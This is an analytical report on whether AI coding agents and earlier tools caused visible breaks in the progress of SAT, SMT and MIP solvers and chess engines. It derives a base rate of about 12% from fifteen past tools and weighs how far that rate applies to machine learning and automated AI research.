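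Agents also work on established SMT solvers. The Copilot agent added support for a new kind of expression to Z3, Microsoft's solver, according to a copy of the Z3 change log on Libre-Chip (2026). This extends what Z3 can read but doesn't show that it became faster.

The SMT contest changed its rules in 2026. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) defines a derived solver as one that extends another group's solver. Such an entry must now include its source code and can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original solver's. The organisers had invited comments in SMT-COMP's *Call for Comments, Preliminary Call for Solvers* (2026). They want the original developers to get the credit when someone else's changes are marginal. They don't mention AI among their reasons, although the rule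 suits a time when anyone can ask an agent for small improvements to a good solver.

There is even less public evidence about agents in integer programming and chess. Researchers have begun to use agents to write and tune add-ons for the MIP solver SCIP. Mittelmann still compares current MIP solvers with one another, but CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi no longer take part. Nobody seems to have repeated Koch and colleagues' comparison of old and new solvers for versions released since 2020, so a change in how fast the best solvers improve could go unnoticed. In chess, Fishtest already tests every change separately, so it could measure what agents contribute.

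### No break so far, and what would show one

The official records show no level jump or slope change caused by agents. SATLUTION is good evidence that a jump is possible, because the agents' role is well documented and its solver's lead is larger than an ordinary year's gain. But that lead is modest compared with past jumps, and the solver hasn't had to meet contest conditions.

Any change in the yearly rate of progress would be too recent to see. The first SAT Competition after SATLUTION took place in July 2026, on new problems, and it usually takes several measurements to detect a higher rate. SATLUTION's progress slowed over successive cycles, which looks more like a one-time gain than a lasting increase. But one run doesn't settle this, because better language models or new ideas could start another round of gains.

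Several contest results would be much stronger evidence:

- **A level jump in SAT.** A solver that agents had rewritten would enter the main track and beat the best other entry by at least 13 of 400 problems. It should also lead on the 5,355 anniversary problems, where fitting the solver to one year's set would help less.
- **A slope change in SAT.** The winners of 2026 to 2029, run on one fixed set and one machine, would gain 20 or more problems out of 400 each year. That is about twice the rate from 2015 to 2021.
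- **A break in SMT.** Solvers improved by agents would pass the 10% threshold in many divisions. Teams must submit the original solver along with the derived one, so each entry comes with its own comparison.
- **A break in constraint programming.** An eligible solver written by agents would beat OR-Tools CP-SAT in the MiniZinc Challenge, and keep its lead on problems from other years.

These results would show when a break happened and how large it was, but attributing it to agents would also require teams to disclose how they used them. The most useful new rule would have each team state in its solver's description which changes came from an agent and report the solver's scores without those changes.

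## What base rate do these records give for machine learning?

Fishtest, the system that tests changes to the chess engine Stockfish, is the only tool discussed so far that passes all three tests for causing a break. Counting it alongside the fourteen other tools whose effects could have shown up by now gives a base rate of about 12%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 25%, and applying it to machine learning adds more uncertainty.

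### Fifteen tools, and four that can't be counted

The table lists the tools from the earlier chapters. A jump is any level jump or slope change that followed a tool within three years, whatever the cause. A mechanism counts only if someone has documented how the tool led to the change.

| Tool | Date | Field | Jump within three years? | Documented mechanism? | Level or slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
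| Optimising compilers | From about 1955 | All | Can't be dated | Yes, small gains | Gradual |
| Numerical libraries | Gradual | Mainly LP | Can't be dated | Yes, size unknown | Unknown |
| Netlib | About 1985 | LP | No | No | – |
| MIPLIB | 1991 | MIP | Yes (1994) | No | Level |
| RSA challenge | 1991 | Factoring | No | No | – |
| DIMACS format | 1993 | SAT | No | No | – |
| Mittelmann's benchmarks | About 1998 | MIP | Yes (1998) | No | Level |
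| COIN-OR | 2000 | MIP | No | No | – |
| Yearly SAT Competition | 2002 | SAT | Yes (2003, 2005) | No | Level |
| MiniSat's code | 2003 | SAT | Yes (2005) | No | Level |
| SCIP | 2005 | MIP | No | No | – |
| Stockfish's code | 2008 | Chess | No | No | – |
| Graphics processors | By 2011 | LP | No (2023) | Yes | Level |
| Fishtest | 2013 | Chess | Yes (2013) | Yes | Slope |
| Compulsory SAT proofs | 2016 | SAT | Yes (2016) | No | Level |
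| Kissat's code | 2020 | SAT | No | No | – |
| HiGHS for MIP | About 2021 | MIP | Not measured | No | Unknown |
| VeriPB proofs | 2023 | SAT | Yes (2026) | In part | Level |
| AI coding agents | 2025 | SAT | Too early | Only outside contests | Unknown |

Compilers and numerical libraries improved gradually, so they have no arrival date to test. HiGHS and coding agents are too recent to judge. That leaves fifteen tools, seven of which came shortly before a jump.

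I made this count myself, and several rows are judgement calls. The 2016 and 2026 jumps in SAT solving are both doubtful, but I included them to make the loose count generous. Graphics processors fail the timing test because their gain came at least twelve years after they became common.

### From counts to rates

The simple share of successes is unreliable when there are few cases. Three failures in a row would give a rate of zero, although the fourth case could easily succeed. The rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With k successes in n cases, the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2):

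- The strict count, which requires all three tests, gives (1 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 2/17, or 12%.
- The loose count, which requires only the right timing, gives (7 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 8/17, or 47%.

If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the strict rate lies between 2% and 26%, and the same chance that the loose rate lies between 28% and 67%. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the cases as independent. For example, the SAT Competition and MiniSat's code both get credit for the same jump in 2005.

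The strict rate depends on a single case, Fishtest. The strongest chess engines as a group didn't speed up, so someone interested only in whole fields would count no successes, which gives 1/17, or 6%. Someone who ignored the delay and counted graphics processors as well as Fishtest would get 3/17, or 18%.

The loose rate falls to 35% if the window is two years instead of three, and rises to 59% if it is five. The loose rate is weak evidence that tools help at all, because four of the six SAT tools came shortly before a jump, and chance alone would produce about three or four such matches at the rate of jumps that SAT researchers estimate.

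The table over-represents famous tools, because people remember a benchmark or a testing system partly for the progress that followed it. Adding fifteen forgotten tools that had no effect would lower the strict rate to 2/32, or 6%.

The sample also favours fields that progressed quickly, which is why *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) repeats Grace's advice to treat her estimates as optimistic. This selection inflates the pace of progress in the records, but it doesn't clearly inflate the share of tools that caused a break, because fast progress in a field can also hide a tool's contribution.

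### How large an effect could the records miss?

A "no" in the table means only that no large change is visible. A typical new version of the MIP solver CPLEX was about 1.9 times as fast as the one before. If a tool had made one version a further 30% faster, that version would have been about 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor. Gurobi 7.0 had the same gain, so the tool's effect would hardly have stood out.

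More recent gains have been smaller but just as uneven. According to METR, Gurobi's four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 brought speed-ups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, so a tool that added 10% in one of those years would have gone unnoticed.

Small changes in the rate of progress are also hard to detect. In chess, a tool that sped up progress by 10% would have added about four points a year to the best engines' ratings, but the two rating lists' yearly gains after 2012 differ by about twice that.

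Records with only two endpoints can hide much larger changes in pace. Progress at 11% a year for one decade and 33% a year for the next would give almost exactly the 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for MIP, so the pace could have tripled halfway through without their comparison showing it.

Even in good records, a one-time gain of about 30% or a 10% to 20% increase in the pace of progress could easily have gone unnoticed. Several of the fifteen tools may have had effects of that size. The base rate covers only large effects that someone could see and explain, and a tool can be very useful without producing one.

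### More research effort can look like a better tool

The number of people working on a problem also changes, and this can mimic a tool's effect or hide it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate how strongly progress responds to research effort. They use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort, and θ reflects how productive that effort is. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace of progress. If β is above 0, further gains get harder as the software improves. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. When effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort.

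| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests on Fishtest | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| LP | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

(The ranges are 90% intervals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error.)

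Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily counts of the tests that volunteers' computers ran. Its fitted values are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Each of the other four estimates combines a single average rate of progress with broad prior assumptions.

The SAT estimate is the least reliable. Based on the disputed Time Leap Challenge, Erdil and colleagues assume that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, or 41% a year. Grace found gains of only 5–15% a year in competition results. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in the number of authors gives a rough r of 4.2 with the 41% rate, but only 0.6 to 1.7 with Grace's.

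Stockfish's record shows how extra effort can be mistaken for the effect of a new tool. According to the fitted values, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and a sixfold increase doubles it. Stockfish's pace more than doubled in 2013, when volunteers began to supply computers. If testing grew at least sixfold that year, the extra effort could account for most of the change, though Fishtest itself brought in part of that effort.

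Effort and difficulty can also hide a tool's benefit. With the same values, each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency slows later progress by 28% if effort stays constant. A tool that made every test 39% more productive would exactly cancel that slowdown. Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year, so it doubled in about 19 months. If such a tool were introduced at the start of those 19 months, the record would show progress at its old pace at the end of them, although without the tool progress would have been 28% slower.

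The equation also predicts that a one-time improvement in research productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose Stockfish is on its long-run path, with tests growing by 23% a year, and a new tool doubles the value of every test. The pace of progress doubles at first, but half of the extra speed is gone after about five years because the easier gains run out sooner. Eventually the engine improves at its old rate again, but it is roughly four times as efficient as it would have been without the tool. A forecaster who measured only the first few years would mistake the temporary speedup for a permanent one.

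These calculations depend on uncertain estimates. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that the number of tests affects Stockfish's progress, but they couldn't rule out that volunteers contribute more when progress looks promising. Their estimate also depends heavily on their method, since simply dividing 55% growth in efficiency by 23% growth in tests gives r = 2.4, almost three times as high.

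### How fast does machine learning improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in machine learning by how much less computing power it takes to train a program to a fixed level of performance. In 2020, OpenAI calculated that training a program to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing power by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. OpenAI warned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks.

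Estimates for language models are higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain at about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for that estimate, recalculated with newer data.

A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability, then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing:

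1. They looked at families of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computing. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points when computing grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
2. They removed that effect from the scores of the leading models. The remaining improvement was 0.297 points a year.
3. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year.

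The first step is the weak one. It uses only three model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The LLaMA 2 family implies a 4-fold gain per year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a 20-fold gain. With the statistical uncertainty for each family included, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to a factor of 50.

Other methods give different figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses falling prices to estimate roughly threefold progress a year in running finished models, rather than training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher figure for how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match an existing model's capabilities.

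| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training for image recognition | 1.7x | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training language models | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running language models | 3x | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training, 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60x | – |

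Even the lowest central estimate, a gain of 70% a year, is more than three times the 22% for MIP solvers. But these figures don't isolate the effect of better algorithms the way rerunning an old solver does. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text that larger models generate to train smaller ones. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of it, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

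*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a much smaller total. It attributes only a 7.5-fold gain over the whole period it covers to algorithmic improvements that all developers shared, while the computing power used to train frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

### Some gains appear only at large scale

Estimates of progress also depend on how much computation goes into training a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the paper found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient when it used 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an extrapolated gain of 91 times at the scale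 of the first transformers in 2017.

Extending the estimate to 10^23 calculations, a scale that models reached in the early 2020s, gives a combined gain since the LSTM of more than 20,000 times. That would be a yearly gain of 2.23 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Measured efficiency could therefore keep rising quickly because developers used more computing, even if they had few new ideas.

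The finding contradicts the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who tested for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. Their evidence came from existing models, which differ in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the headline gain depends on extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. I think the experiments are good evidence that scale matters, but a poor guide to the size of its effect in the largest models.

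SAT solvers showed a similar effect, as the 2019 winner gained little when run on a 1999 computer. In machine learning, though, the scale of the largest models changes every year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train them grows about fivefold a year. If a new programming tool arrived during such growth, recorded progress could speed up even if the tool contributed nothing.

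### How well could anyone detect a break?

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, it did so within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

A forecaster can combine that error rate with the base rate. Suppose 12% of new tools double the pace of progress, the method detects every doubling, and nothing else affects the pace. Out of 1,000 tools, the method would correctly flag about 120 and wrongly flag about 330 of the other 880. A flagged tool would have only about a 26% chance of having doubled the pace, up from 12% before the test.

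In the real data, the method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2. That was several months before the first reasoning models, the usual explanation for the speedup. The date is uncertain, and the method does not identify a cause.

### Reasons to apply the base rate

Machine learning and solver research both measure progress by how much less time or computing a newer method needs for the same result. The best equivalents of the SAT Museum are public speedruns, in which people compete to train a model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as possible. METR reports that the nanoGPT speedrun, for a small language model, cut training time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

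These records include contributions from AI, but so far they look much like the solver records. The nanoGPT speedrun record attributes five improvements to AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the total gain. In a speedrun on the image collection CIFAR-10, an AI system cut the previous record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. METR found no clear change of slope in either speedrun, although it used AI agents to collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain. Speedruns also use small models, so they may miss methods that help only at large scale.

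Machine learning also resembles SAT solving in having shared code and public benchmarks. Researchers can build on published models much as SAT teams build on Kissat, and benchmark scores show who is ahead. But the largest AI companies keep many of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that differences between developers can change the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. This secrecy makes the frontier of machine learning more like commercial MIP solvers than SAT solving, and it means a break in the trend could occur inside a company long before it appeared in public.

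The estimated returns to research effort overlap too. Besides the figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. That is higher than the figure for chess but within the range for LP. This overlap only modestly supports using the base rate, because the ranges are wide enough for very different fields to overlap.

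### Reasons for caution

Machine learning experiments often need far more computing power than solver tests. A SAT developer can try a change on hundreds of problems in hours, while a change to a large language model may need an expensive training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. A tool that saves programming time doesn't remove that need. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computing power for training to use them.

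This would make ordinary tools less likely to cause a break in machine learning than in solver research. But more efficient training loosens the limit by letting researchers run more experiments on the same machines, as OpenAI pointed out in 2020. Better data may also help without a larger training run. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year even though training compute grew little, and it thinks better data is probably the reason.

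Staff and spending have also grown much faster in machine learning than in the older fields. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.3 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Tests on Fishtest grew by only 23% a year. At those rates, a tool that doubled every researcher's output would match about ten months of hiring at an AI laboratory, but more than three years of growth in testing at Stockfish, so its effect would be much easier to overlook at the laboratory.

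Comparing progress with staff numbers and computing budgets can partly correct for this. For example, if hiring slowed sharply while progress continued at the same pace, better tools would become a more plausible explanation. But AI companies publish little of this data, and headcount is a poor measure of research effort when some employees use thousands of dollars of agent time each day.

The most important difference is that AI agents can do research themselves. A compiler makes a researcher faster, but it doesn't suggest an experiment, run it and use the result to improve the next compiler. If software did all the research, research effort (I) would be proportional to the software's own efficiency (A). Replacing I with A in Erdil and colleagues' equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than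 1.

Each doubling of efficiency would slow progress by about 6% with Stockfish's values, but speed it up by about a third with the median values for computer vision. So a small difference in r determines whether the feedback dies out or strengthens. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to Stockfish, because it has the best data, and treats its value as weak evidence against runaway progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* draws on several fields and concludes that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would favour acceleration.

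Tadepalli adds a second condition. Agents must become more efficient, so that more of them can run on the same machines, and they must also take over new research tasks quickly enough that people don't hold up the work. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this figure isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. His model also leaves out the possibility of a shortage of computing power for experiments slowing research.

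Other limits could weaken the feedback even if agents become good researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an argument that millions of automated researchers might be hard to coordinate, because someone must divide up their work and combine the results. In a July 2026 note, METR guesses that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would only about double the overall pace of research and development. These arguments suggest that agents would have a smaller effect than their output implies, but not that the effect would be comparable to a compiler's.

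### A new library and a new researcher

For an ordinary tool, such as a library that makes neural networks easier to program, I would start with a 6% to 12% chance of a visible break within three years that is traceable to the tool. I would use the lower figure for an obscure library or a question about the whole field. Good evidence could justify a higher figure, for instance if the library removed a delay that held up most experiments, as Fishtest did for Stockfish. Even then, I would expect the faster pace to fade, and I would allow for the possibility of a useful gain of 10% or 20% that never shows up in the record.

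The same starting point is reasonable for an AI agent that only helps people write code. It becomes much less informative as agents choose experiments, run them and learn from the results, because none of the fifteen tools did any of that. Agents also change quickly. Tadepalli cites measurements in which the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every four to seven months, so an agent at the end of a three-year window may be very different from the one at the start.

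For such agents, direct measurements deserve more weight than the base rate. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The cause of this speedup is uncertain, but the estimate is more relevant than anything that happened after MIPLIB or the first SAT Competition. The older records also help in judging such a figure, because they show how easily the effect of a new method, more staff or a larger computing budget can be mistaken for the effect of a tool.
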